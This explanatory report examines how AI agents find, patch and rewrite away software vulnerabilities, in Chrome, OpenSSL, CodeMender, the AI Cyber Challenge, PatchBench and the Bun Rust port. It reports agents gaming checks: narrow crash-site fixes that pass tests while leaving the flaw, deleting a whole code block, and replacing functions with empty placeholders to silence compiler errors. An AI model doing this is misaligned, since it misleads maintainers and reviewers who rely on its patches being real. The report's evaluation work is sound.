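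Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. Some press reports, including Kumail Shah's *Google says AI fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome* (2026), credited AI with all the fixes, but Google's post does not. It describes language models as "generating candidate fixes for most vulnerabilities" and does not give the share of bugs that AI found.

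The closest available figure for the share of vulnerabilities found by AI covers only Chrome 149. Security Boulevard's *Google Patches 429 Chrome Vulnerabilities in Major Browser Update* (2026) counted 429 fixes, more than 100 of them for flaws rated critical or high. *Chrome 149 patches 429 vulnerabilities in single update*, from the news aggregator Particle News, reported that Google itself had found 371 of them, or 86%. AI may not have found all 371, because Google's staff and fuzzers find bugs too, and release notes such as Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) credit these flaws to "Google" without naming a tool. Some of the outside researchers who found the other 58 may also have used AI. By March 2026 the Chrome team had received more bug reports than in the whole of 2025.

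AI is still the most likely cause of most of the increase. The number of fixes rose about elevenfold just after the team deployed its new agents, and nothing else in Google's account would explain such a large jump. But the exact share of the bugs that AI found is unknown.

### Mandiant's harness

Mandiant, the Google company that investigates break-ins, uses agents to look for a wider range of flaws. Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes its Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness, which Mandiant disclosed after using it internally for ten months. Suppose Mandiant points it at an online shop that shows customers their invoices. The harness would work through these stages:

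1. **Threat modelling.** An agent maps the code, works out what kind of software it is and marks parts to skip. A person reviews the result.
2. **Entry points.** Agents look for every place where outside input comes in, such as the web address that returns an invoice when given its number.
3. **Context.** For each entry point, an agent gathers the related code from elsewhere, such as the login check and the function that loads invoices.
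4. **Hypotheses.** Separate agents look for missing permission checks and for dangerous paths that input can take through the program. One might suggest that any logged-in customer can read other customers' invoices.
5. **Validation.** Several agents assess each hypothesis, with settings that make their answers vary more. Another agent combines their views and marks the hypothesis as confirmed, disproven or rejected.
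6. **Human check.** A consultant tries to exploit every confirmed flaw, here by requesting someone else's invoice, and discards it if the attempt fails.

The last stage is necessary because, unlike the memory errors that Naptime's controller could verify automatically, a missing permission check causes no crash.

During an investigation into stolen company code, the harness found more than 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days. Speed mattered because the thieves could search the same code. Over its ten months, the harness had scanned tens of millions of lines and produced tens of thousands of findings, but only 12 flaws had received CVE numbers, with another dozen still going through disclosure. The low count does not mean that nearly all the findings were false, because CVE numbers mostly go to flaws in widely used software, and flaws in a client's private code would usually not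 receive one.

Mandiant also tested the harness on code in which it had planted flaws. According to SecurityBrief US, Mandiant avoided public collections of known vulnerabilities because models might have learned the answers during training. Help Net Security doesn't report a score from these tests or how many findings the consultants rejected.

### Twelve flaws in OpenSSL

The best evidence from outside Google concerns OpenSSL, the encryption library in which an AI-written fuzz harness found a flaw in 2024. On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL published twelve newly discovered vulnerabilities, all reported by AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools. AISLE says its autonomous analyser found all twelve and suggested the fixes OpenSSL adopted for five. Some of the flaws dated back to 1998. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), wrote that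 this change was coming "faster than expected" and warned that both attackers and defenders would use the capability.

AISLE profits from such claims, but OpenSSL's developers decided what counted as a vulnerability and rated the severity. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* lists one of the twelve as High, one as Moderate and ten as Low. It credits AISLE's researchers by name, and in one case also a researcher from another company. The credits confirm where the reports came from, but only AISLE can say how much of the work its AI, rather than its staff, did.

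The High-severity flaw is in the code that reads certain encrypted messages. OpenSSL copied a value from the message into a fixed-size space without checking the value's length, and before checking whether the message was authentic. So an attacker needed no key, only a target program that accepts such messages from strangers. According to the AISLE announcement that Schneier reproduces, people soon developed exploits and posted them online.

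Most of the others would be of little use to an attacker. One is in a filter that OpenSSL's own command-line programs typically use only on VMS, an old operating system. Another can leave up to 15 bytes of a message unencrypted, but only if an application calls a low-level function directly instead of the usual one. Two more can at worst crash a program that reads a malicious key file, and applications seldom accept key files from strangers. All are real mistakes in important code, but fixing ten of the twelve made OpenSSL's users only slightly safer.

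### Why the counts mislead

The OpenSSL ratings show that the number of vulnerabilities found is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Most organisations score severity with CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10, but they disagree about the same flaw, so the scores are of limited help.

| Flaw | Rating | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-6965, SQLite | Red Hat: Important, 7.7 | INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute: 9.8 on one version of CVSS, 7.2 on a newer one |
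| CVE-2025-15467, OpenSSL | OpenSSL: High | 9.8 from the US standards body NIST, according to AISLE in January 2026; 8.8 according to AISLE in April |
| CVE-2026-28386, OpenSSL | OpenSSL: Low | 9.1 from the US National Vulnerability Database |

Much of the disagreement is about reachability, meaning whether an attacker can get hostile data to the faulty code in practice. OpenSSL's developers know which programs use which functions, so they lower their ratings when the faulty code is hard to reach. A general scorer may have to assume that attackers can reach it. A company that fixes flaws in order of CVSS score could therefore spend time on one that nobody can reach.

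When several teams search the same software, adding up their published totals counts some flaws more than once. Fort, in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, reports that AISLE found five of the seven flaws that OpenSSL published in April 2026. Anthropic also reported one of the five, 63 days after AISLE, and researchers at the Chinese company Tencent reported two others.

Hardly anyone publishes how many false reports these agents make. Neither Google's posts about Big Sleep and Chrome nor AISLE's about OpenSSL include the number of findings people had to reject. An agent that makes 20 good reports saves maintainers work if it makes only five bad ones, but may take more of their time than it saves if it makes 2,000. Bad reports already burden volunteers. AISLE notes that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its rewards for bug reports because of a flood of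 AI-generated spam, at a time when AISLE was reporting genuine flaws to it.

Totals can also leave out some of the best work. AISLE found six more OpenSSL bugs that never received a CVE number because the developers fixed them before any release contained them. The 20 or so bugs that Chrome's checks stopped in May have no CVE numbers for the same reason. Fixing a bug before release protects users better than patching it later, since nobody has to install anything.

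Finally, the number of flaws an agent finds depends on how much computing the search uses. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 on Naptime's buffer-overflow tests with one attempt and 1.00 with ten, using the same tools. Project Zero stated how long it ran AFL on SQLite but not how much computing Big Sleep used, so nobody can compare how much computing the two used. Google (2026) listed 327 security fixes in Chrome 152 in August, down from 429 in Chrome 149 in June. The fall could mean that the agents are running out of flaws to find, or only that Google searched less, and it is impossible to tell which without knowing how much computing went into each release.

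## How does CodeMender write a patch, and how often are AI patches correct?

Agents like Big Sleep make software safer only if someone repairs the flaws they find. Google DeepMind built CodeMender to write the patches. When Popa and Flynn announced it in October 2025, they argued that people alone would find it increasingly difficult to keep up with the flaws AI was uncovering.

### From a crash to a patch

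The first version ran on Google's Gemini Deep Think models. Popa and Flynn do not set out a strict order of steps, but the work goes roughly like this:

1. The agent runs the program in a debugger and browses the source code to find the cause of the flaw. Static analysis examines the code without running it, dynamic analysis records what the program does while it runs, and fuzzing supplies more inputs.
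2. It can put questions about the code to an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values satisfy a set of conditions. For `parse_name`, the example function in the section on fuzzing, the question would be whether any length can pass both checks and still exceed 16. A fuzzer only tries samples, but a solver can show that no such length exists.
3. The agent writes a patch and compiles it. If the compiler reports errors or the project's tests fail, it revises the patch.
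4. It looks for regressions, meaning things that worked before the change and no longer do. Differential testing runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares the results. A second language model acts as a judge, comparing the old code with the new and deciding whether the function still does the same job. If the judge objects, the agent tries again.
5. Google's researchers review every patch that passes, and then submit it to the project's own developers.

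### When the crash is far from the cause

In one of Google's published cases, the crash report showed a heap buffer overflow, which is a write past the end of a block of memory that the program requested while running. The underlying mistake was in how the program managed its stack of open XML elements. XML is a text format in which elements can contain other elements, and a program reading it uses a stack to keep track of those it has opened but not yet closed.

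A simplified version shows how that can cause an overflow somewhere else. Suppose the program fails to remove an element from the stack in one rare situation. Nothing crashes, but the stack now has an extra entry. Much later, another function uses the size of the stack to decide where to write, and it writes one place too far. AddressSanitizer stops the program and lists the functions that were running when the overflow happened. The function that made the mistake finished long before, so it isn't on the list. A length check at the point of the crash would prevent the crash but leave the extra entry on the stack.

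CodeMender found the real cause, and its patch changed only a few lines. In a second case it repaired an object-lifetime error, in which parts of a program are inconsistent about how long a piece of memory stays in use. That patch also had to change the project's own system for generating C code, because a repair made only in the generated files would normally disappear the next time the generator ran.

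AI agents often patch this kind of flaw incorrectly. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a program calls a function, mruby's compiler passes up to 14 arguments separately and packs 15 or more into a single list. Some assignments use two extra places, so the compiler should start packing at 13 ordinary arguments, but one check used 14. With exactly 13, the compiler passed 15 separate values when the part of mruby that runs the program expected a list. That part treated an ordinary value as the address of a list and read memory it should not have touched.

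mruby's developers corrected the check in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a test at the point of the crash, to make sure that the first value really was a list. The reported crash stopped. But the same mistake still caused a crash when a program assigned to part of an array instead of part of a string. And if the first argument happened to be a list, mruby took it for the complete set of arguments and carried on with the wrong data, without any error. This is arguably worse than a crash, because nobody would notice.

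### The 72 fixes

In its first six months, CodeMender produced 72 security fixes that open-source projects accepted, some in projects as large as 4.5 million lines of code. The size of these projects suggests that the agent can navigate a large codebase, but it is little indication of how difficult the fixes were.

Popa and Flynn do not say how many patches CodeMender attempted, how many Google's reviewers or the projects' maintainers rejected, or what the work cost. The 72 patches could come from 80 attempts or 2,000. They also do not separate repairs of known flaws from preventive rewriting, such as the bounds checks CodeMender added to libwebp. They promised technical papers in the following months.

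Even so, the 72 fixes are better evidence than a benchmark score in one respect, because the maintainers who accepted them know their own code and didn't have to take them. The fixes also suggest progress since Google's earlier attempt to have language models repair crashes found by fuzzing, which fixed 15% of the bugs in its own test set, according to Meta (2025).

### The 2026 releases

Google announced CodeMender's cloud preview on 21 July 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*). The preview looks for and fixes flaws in C, C++, Go, Java, Python, Ruby, Rust, TypeScript and JavaScript code.

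The main addition is a test between finding a flaw and fixing it. CodeMender writes a proof-of-concept exploit (a harmless demonstration attack) and runs it in a sandbox (an isolated environment) on the customer's own machines. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* says this will "definitively prove exploitability". A working exploit does prove that a flaw is exploitable, but if the exploit fails, a more skilled attacker might still succeed. A customer who uses the test to decide which flaws to ignore is therefore taking a risk.

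CodeMender then writes a patch, and a model judges whether the software still behaves as intended. The developer sees the patch as a diff, a listing of the changed lines. Google Cloud says that a developer has to review and approve each patch before it is applied to the customer's repository.

On 29 July, Kilian and Ingram announced that Google had connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory-safety flaw in a C or C++ project, it passes the crash details and the relevant source code to CodeMender, which investigates several possible causes in parallel. Google tests the resulting patch in an isolated environment to confirm that it compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's functional tests. If it does, the maintainers receive it with the bug report.

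The restriction to C and C++ memory errors makes sense because a sanitizer clearly shows whether the crash has stopped. Projects already enrolled in OSS-Fuzz receive patches automatically but can opt out by changing a setting. Google checks each project's rules and sends no patches to those that restrict AI-written code. Google engineers review the patches themselves, which Kilian and Ingram describe as a temporary measure for the beta phase.

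Google does not appear to have published the number of patches CodeMender has produced or the number that maintainers have accepted. The best evidence on how far to trust such patches therefore comes from research on other agents.

### Why a patch can pass every test and still be wrong

Consider `parse_name` again, where a 30-byte name overflowed a 16-byte space. Here are three possible patches:

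```c
if (n == 30) return -1;          /* A: refuses the length that crashed */
if (n > sizeof name) return -1;  /* B: refuses every name over 16 bytes */
char name[255];                  /* C: makes room for the longest name */
```

All three patches compile and stop the reported crash. If the project's only test uses the name "Ann", all three pass it. Patch A doesn't fix the bug, because a 31-byte name still overflows, and a little more fuzzing would reveal this.

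B and C both remove the flaw, but they can't both be right. If the format allows names of up to 255 bytes, B makes the program refuse valid messages. If the format limits names to 16 bytes, C accepts messages that it should refuse. Comparing the patched programs with the original can't show which patch is right, because both match the original on every name it handled correctly, so someone has to know the rules of the format.

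Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes all the available tests, and "correct" only if it really repairs the defect. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, a 2026 study of AI repair systems, notes that a plausible patch can also remove a useful feature or add a new vulnerability. Each of the usual checks catches some of these mistakes:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
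|---|---|---|
| Compiling | Code that doesn't build | Nearly everything else |
| Re-running the crashing input | Patches with no effect | Other inputs that reach the same flaw |
| The project's own tests | Damage to features that have tests | Damage to code that no test runs |
| Fuzzing the patched program | Narrow fixes such as A, and new memory errors | Wrong results that cause no crash |
| Comparing results with the original program | Unwanted changes on inputs that the original handled well | Cases like mruby, where the original already gave wrong results |
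| A model as judge | Suspicious changes that no test covers | Mistakes that the judge shares with the model that wrote the patch |
| Human review | Misunderstandings of what the code is for | Whatever a hurried reviewer overlooks |

The weakness of the project's own tests matters most, because people tend to trust them. *DeepDiff* (2026) points out that these tests may never run the code that the patch changed.

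### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of automatic patching is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA with ARPA-H, the US agency for health research. Team Atlanta found a SQLite flaw during the semifinal and won the final in August 2025.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the final from its database and the teams' code. Seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source projects in C and Java. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers planted most of the flaws so that the models could not simply recall a published fix. Teams earned up to six points for a patch and up to two for an input that demonstrated a flaw, and they lost points if they submitted many wrong answers. The organisers tested each patch against the crashing inputs from all the teams.

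According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, the teams together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, or 68% of the total. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the total at 70 and the patch rate at 61%. Zhang and colleagues also count 63 and mention that the organisers left five projects out of the scoring, which may explain the difference.

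The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. ARPA-H reported 18 at the time, with 11 patches, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams patched 12. All 11 early patches were for Java projects. According to DARPA's slides, the teams had found six such flaws in C and patched none of them.

ARPA-H puts the average cost at about $152 per task and compares this with bug bounties, which can run to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the $152 isn't the cost of a patch, because DARPA counted four kinds of success, including finding a flaw and judging whether a warning was genuine. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. That figure overstates the cost of a patch because the money also paid for searching and for several teams solving the same problem. The actual cost is somewhere between the two figures.

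Patch quality varied enormously:

| Team | Patches counted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 84% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79% |
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% |
| Theori | 63 | 32% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 23% |

Two more teams submitted seven patches between them. Across all seven teams, about 99 of 202 patches (49%) were correct. Theori and Fuzzing Brain lowered the average, and most of their wrong patches came in bursts on one or two projects, probably because of their submission strategies. All of Shellphish's patches were correct, and it probably helped that the team fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting. But Shellphish submitted far fewer patches than Team Atlanta, which got 31 right.

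Zhang and colleagues then examined the patches that had passed the automatic checks. They gave the crashing input for each of the 63 planted flaws to two agents, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, produced 53 patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, but human experts judged 20 of them (38%) to be wrong. MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent by Team Atlanta, produced 57 such patches, and 26 of them (46%) were wrong.

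Some of the mistakes were hard to spot. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures, because it mishandled the neighbouring pixels needed to convert each pixel's colour. In several programs with endless loops, the agents capped the number of repetitions without fixing the error that kept the loop going. Another patch made a program leak memory by removing a command that released it.

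### Newer models

Models have improved since then. In February 2026, Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* repeated the experiment on the same 63 crashes with ten combinations of newer models and coding agents. The best combination repaired about 45 (71%), up from 33 (52%) for Claude Code in the earlier test. Among patches that passed the automatic checks, about 20% from the best combination and about 40% from the weakest were still wrong. Team Atlanta reviewed all 630 results by hand but ran each combination only once, so small differences between combinations mean little.

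They found 145 patches that passed every automatic check but were wrong. Of these, 55 changed what the program normally does, and 38 treated a symptom rather than the underlying flaw. Some patches reflected poor judgement about security. For a variant of the flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library, many agents still allowed remote lookups over approved protocols, when the correct fix was to switch the lookups off.

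Team Atlanta also gave several agents' patches for the same flaw to another model and had it choose the one most likely to be correct. This nearly always matched or beat the best single agent, and three candidate patches were enough. Comparing the patches probably helps because a fix for the cause looks different from a check added where the program crashes.

Shen and colleagues introduced a harder test in September 2026 because they suspected that agents were doing well on older benchmarks for the wrong reasons. OpenAI's coding agent Codex passed 97.3% of tasks on one of these, SEC-bench. But on average, about a quarter of the patches from the three agents they tested closely resembled the fixes that the projects' developers had published years earlier, which the models had probably seen in training. The agents also tended to edit the functions named in the crash report, even when the cause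 was elsewhere.

PatchBench therefore uses 213 old flaws in C and C++ projects, each with a proper fix outside the functions in the crash report. The researchers moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, so that a memorised patch would no longer fit. Then they wrote a correct patch by hand. An agent solved a task if its patch stopped the crash for every related input that fuzzing had found (typically a few dozen), gave the same results as the correct patch on harmless inputs, and passed the project's tests.

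| Agent and model | Stopped the original crash | Stopped all related crashes | Solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, Team Atlanta's competition system | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | not given | 45.3% |

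Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task lifted Codex's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%. About half of the Codex patches that stopped the crash but failed the later checks added a narrow test near the crash, as in the mruby case. Other patches were cruder. One agent handled an overflow in nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that extracted details from encrypted connections.

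These rates are worse than an ordinary project should expect, because Shen and colleagues deliberately picked flaws with misleading crash reports. In SEC-bench, the developers' fix lay outside the crash report in 92 of 300 tasks, so PatchBench represents roughly the harder third of such flaws. However, when the researchers read the Codex and Atlantis patches that had passed every PatchBench check, they found that about 7% still left part of the cause in place.

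Two smaller studies had similar results. *Why LLMs Fail*, a 2026 study, found that only 24.8% of its model-written security patches were fully correct. Off-by-1 Labs, 1Password's research group, tested two models on six vulnerabilities. According to noze's *Model-generated patches*, 26.0% of the patches fixed the flaw without changing the program's behaviour, and another 20.1% fixed it but changed the behaviour. A third of the successful patches were fragile because they blocked a particular input instead of removing the cause. The percentages are rough because there were only six vulnerabilities, but Shen and colleagues found the same problem with fragile patches in a larger study.

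### How far the results apply to CodeMender

Nobody outside Google has published a comparable test of CodeMender. Its preview uses Gemini 3.5 Flash by default, according to Poireault, and in PatchBench that model solved 44.1% of the tasks with OpenHands, a general-purpose open-source agent. CodeMender ought to do better because it adds security tools, a judge and further checks. It can also withhold doubtful patches. PatchBench counts a missing patch as a failure, but maintainers need a high share of the patches they receive to be correct, and withholding doubtful ones can keep that share high.

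AI patches are also probably less reliable on newly discovered flaws. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes the patching part of Team Atlanta's winning system. Among the planted flaws it repaired in the final, for which the organisers had prepared good tests, only 1 patch in 33 was plausible but wrong. Among the flaws that nobody had planted, 10 in 14 were. In one of these, a Java program crashed while reading badly formed data, and the patch caught the error and returned nothing, without fixing the faulty reading code. Fourteen cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the flaws that OSS-Fuzz passes to CodeMender also have no tests written for them in advance, because nobody knew about them.

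CodeMender compares the old and new versions of the software, but this only partly makes up for missing tests. Shen and colleagues could compare each patch with a known correct one, but no such patch exists in real use. As they point out, a comparison with the flawed program can't allow for behaviour that a correct patch should change. The judge has a similar difficulty because it has to infer what the software's developers intended, and the code doesn't always reveal this, as patches B and C show.

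Human review is therefore the most important of Google's checks, and also the most expensive. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, model fees were about $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval, while checking each agent's patches by hand took a person-week. Google's engineers review the OSS-Fuzz patches during the beta phase. If they stop before the automatic checks improve, maintainers will have to find the wrong patches themselves.

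## Can AI remove whole classes of vulnerability by rewriting code?

A patch fixes one known flaw. Developers can also rewrite code so that attackers can no longer exploit a whole class of vulnerabilities with the same cause, including those nobody has found yet. Most of this work deals with memory-safety errors such as buffer overflows, because a compiler can check for them.

### One overflow, three versions

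The `parse_name` example went wrong because it copied a 30-byte name into a 16-byte space. Here is the copying step as a separate function, in ordinary C, in C with bounds annotations, and in Rust:

```c
/* Ordinary C */
void copy_name(char *out, size_t space, const uint8_t *in, size_t n) {
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        out[i] = in[i];        /* nothing compares i with space */
}

/* C with bounds annotations */
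void copy_name(char *__counted_by(space) out, size_t space,
               const uint8_t *__counted_by(n) in, size_t n) {
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        out[i] = in[i];        /* the compiler adds: stop if i >= space */
}
```

```rust
// Rust
fn copy_name(out: &mut [u8], input: &[u8]) {
    for i in 0..input.len() {
        out[i] = input[i];     // stops if i >= out.len()
    }
}
```

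The ordinary version writes 14 bytes past the end of the block. An attacker who chooses those bytes may be able to take control of the program by overwriting something important, such as the address it will jump to next. In the annotated version, `__counted_by(space)` marks `space` as the variable that holds the block's size. The compiler then adds a check that halts the program when `i` reaches 16. In Rust, a reference to a block of memory includes the block's length, so the check needs no annotation.

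All three versions still contain the programmer's mistake, since none of them rejects a name that is too long. But in the last two, the mistake causes a crash instead of a takeover. An attacker can still do harm by sending the same message repeatedly to keep a service offline.

Rust also prevents use-after-free errors, in which a program releases a block of memory and later uses it by mistake. A bounds check doesn't catch these errors because the access is within the block's old limits. The Rust compiler tracks which variable owns each block and rejects any program that uses a block after releasing it.

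### Bounds checks in libwebp

Google has used CodeMender to add annotations like these to parts of the image library libwebp. An attacker used a flaw in libwebp (CVE-2023-4863) against iPhones. The annotations work with the `-fbounds-safety` compiler option.

Annotating old C code is slow because someone has to work out which variable holds the length of each block. A wrong annotation may stop the code compiling or make it crash on valid pictures. In one example that Popa and Flynn published, the compiler reported an error on the pointer `bit_depths`, and CodeMender had to find out how the surrounding code used it.

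Popa and Flynn say the annotations would have made CVE-2023-4863 and most other buffer overflows in the annotated code "unexploitable forever". This is a fair claim about attackers taking over a program, but a malicious picture could still crash the program that opened it. Only copies of libwebp compiled with the option switched on are protected. Popa and Flynn don't say how much of the library CodeMender annotated or how much the checks slow it down.

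### Hardened standard libraries

C++ programs can get many of the same checks without anyone annotating the code. C++ programmers often keep data in a `std::vector`, a standard-library list that records its own length. The library normally doesn't compare a requested position with that length, but a hardened version does, and it halts the program if the position is out of range.

Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reports the results of switching on a hardened library, which checks for out-of-bounds memory access, across its servers, including those for Search, Gmail and YouTube. The checks reduced performance by 0.30% on average, so a service that needed 1,000 machines would need about three more. They uncovered over 1,000 bugs, and Google expects them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 a year. Crashes caused by illegal memory access fell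 by 30%. The checks also disrupted an exercise in which Google staff played the attackers.

The main risk is that hidden mistakes become crashes. A program may have read one item past the end of a list for years without the stray value mattering, but with hardening it halts. Slides on the hardening work from LLVM (2025), the compiler project that maintains the library, list this among the concerns engineers had to answer. Google therefore turned the checks on in its tests first, where they exposed hundreds of bugs, and then spent several months extending them to its live services.

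Hardening covers only data that a program reaches through the standard library. In the slides' example, the library can check `v[offset]`, where `v` is a vector, but not `p[i]`, where `p` is a bare memory address with no recorded length. Hardening also can't prevent use-after-free in general. By Google's count, out-of-bounds access accounted for 40% of the memory-safety exploits that attackers used over about a decade, so even perfect bounds checking would not stop many of the others.

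Any C++ project can take this route without AI. LLVM's documentation recommends a "fast" mode for most projects, and according to the C++ expert Sutter, the 2026 edition of the C++ standard includes a hardened library. A project seems to have little reason to pay a model to translate its code before trying this.

### How a language model translates C into Rust

Translation offers the most protection of the three routes and is the most difficult. Rust is the usual target because it is about as fast as C and suits operating systems and other low-level software. DARPA, which ran the AI Cyber Challenge, funds the TRACTOR research programme to automate the work. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* argues that finding bugs isn't enough, and sets the goal of producing code that matches a skilled Rust developer's in quality and style. TRACTOR's manager, Dan Wallach, told Hurley (2024) that organisations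 can't afford to rewrite all their old code by hand.

Intel takes part in TRACTOR with a tool called IDEAS. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, describe how it works:

1. **Split.** Ordinary software divides the C project into functions, data structures and global variables, and puts them in order so that each piece comes after the pieces it depends on.
2. **Translate.** The model receives one piece, the relevant Rust written so far and examples of C code that uses the piece. The examples can be essential. One C structure had a field called `hash_table` that was only a bare address, and nothing in the structure showed what it pointed to. A function elsewhere did. Given that function, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right type in ten attempts out of ten.
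3. **Compile.** If the Rust compiler reports an error, the model tries again.
4. **Compare.** The tool connects the new Rust to the remaining C, and uses differential testing to check the mixed program against the original. If the results differ, the model translates the piece again from scratch.

When every piece has passed, the tool removes the code that connected the two languages.

The Rust compiler can't check everything a program needs to do, such as calling a C library or controlling hardware. Programmers put such code in a block marked `unsafe` and have to check its safety themselves. A translator can move C code into `unsafe` blocks almost unchanged, which produces valid Rust that still contains the old overflows. *AdaTrans* (2026) found that one existing tool put 97.94% of its generated lines in such blocks. AdaTrans, a translator based on a language model, used them in only 1.19%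 of the programs it translated successfully. Asking a model for a translation without AdaTrans did about as well, at 1.05%, so current models seem to avoid `unsafe` without much help, at least on small programs.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *C-to-Rust Fallacy*, tested whether translating C into Rust removes flaws. They ran four tools on 116 C test programs that each contained a known memory error. Of the 464 translations, 342 did not compile. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 cut that number to 51, mostly with small repairs. But 177 of the translations still contained the original memory error, and the tools had introduced 77 new bugs. Three of the four tools first convert the C into unsafe Rust and then make as much of it safe as they can, so an error can survive in the code that remains unsafe. All four tools date from before May 2025, so the results are a poor guide to newer systems.

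IDEAS avoids the problem by forbidding `unsafe` in the translated code, a rule the compiler enforces. The translation can still be wrong in other ways. Arvinte and Cornelius used it with Claude Opus 4.6 to translate about 112,000 lines of C, a command-line program based on libgit2, a library for handling code archives. They left out the project's tests because they wanted to know whether a developer could repair an automatic, memory-safe translation cheaply and with little effort. The resulting Rust compiled with no `unsafe` blocks, and the `git help` command worked, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. The translation compared the addresses of two objects instead of their contents, so it always treated them as different, an error that doesn't violate memory safety. The model had also left several functions as empty placeholders.

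One developer with an AI assistant spent about eight hours and $6.50 in model fees repairing it. The official benchmark script then ran without crashing, and the output of `git blame` on a large project exactly matched the original's. These results are encouraging, but the checks cover a small part of what the library does.

### Benchmark scores

A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory assembled 80 C projects for TRACTOR, of 150 to 3,000 lines, chosen because they use memory in ways that are hard to translate. Arvinte and Cornelius ran IDEAS on all of them, with and without test results as feedback during translation.

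| Model | Projects passing every test, without feedback | With feedback | Share of individual tests passed, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63 of 80 | 70 of 80 | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 of 80 | 75 of 80 | 99.4% |

Even the better model failed at least one test on five projects, though it passed nearly all the tests overall. The tests were also unusually good because experts wrote them for this purpose, while many C projects have patchy ones. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 of the projects. On average, these ran 88% of the branches and cost $13 per project, and translations that used them as feedback did no worse than those that used the experts' tests. But when a model derives tests from the old code, any mistakes in that code become part of the expected behaviour.

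### The Bun port

The largest published example of AI translation is the port of Bun from Zig to Rust. Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs and has over 22 million downloads a month. Zig, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has reasons to present the port favourably, but he also lists its mistakes in detail.

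Bun had many use-after-free errors and memory leaks, although its developers ran AddressSanitizer on every change and fuzzed it around the clock. Sumner and Claude first wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust and a list of how long each piece of memory should stay in use. After a trial on three files, Claude translated all 1,448. For each file, one instance of the model wrote the Rust, two others looked for mistakes, and another made corrections. At the peak, about 64 instances worked at once. Unlike IDEAS, this process did no testing until every file had been translated, and the first attempts to compile the code produced about 16,000 errors. At one point Claude removed such errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders, as in the libgit2 case, and Sumner had to change the instructions.

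The port depended on Bun's test suite, which is written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one platform the suite contained 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the Rust code on 14 May, after every test had passed on every platform. He estimates that the model fees were about $165,000 and that the work would have taken three engineers a year.

In May a bug report on Bun's Rust port showed that code with no `unsafe` blocks could reach freed memory through a type called `PathString`. As Random Chaos explains, a program could create a `PathString` from a file path, free the path, and then read it through the `PathString`. This breaks Rust's central guarantee of memory safety. According to abhay-byte's *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), the fix proposed at the time was to mark the function as `unsafe`, which warns programmers but leaves the danger in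 place. On Hacker News, one developer thought such mistakes were reasonable in the first stage of a port, as long as the team later corrected them.

The report relied on Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and checks for illegal memory use. Bun's developers have since added Miri to their automatic tests for a growing part of the code. But Miri can only detect errors that occur when the code runs under it, and according to Rust's documentation, a clean result doesn't prove that code is sound.

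kt3k's *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a digest of changes to the project, counts 36 reachable security issues that the team patched in the week of the merge, though some or all may have come from the Zig version. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all now fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the expression inside it, while Rust's `debug_assert!` drops it from released software. One such expression updated a list of files, so the feature that relied on the list worked in development but broke for users.

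Another regression shows a benefit of the port. The Zig code had an error that could make it write just past the end of a list. The Rust version copied the error and also mistakenly made the list much shorter, so large projects began to reach its end. When that happened, Rust halted the program, whereas the Zig code, as Bun had compiled it for macOS and Linux, would have written into other memory.

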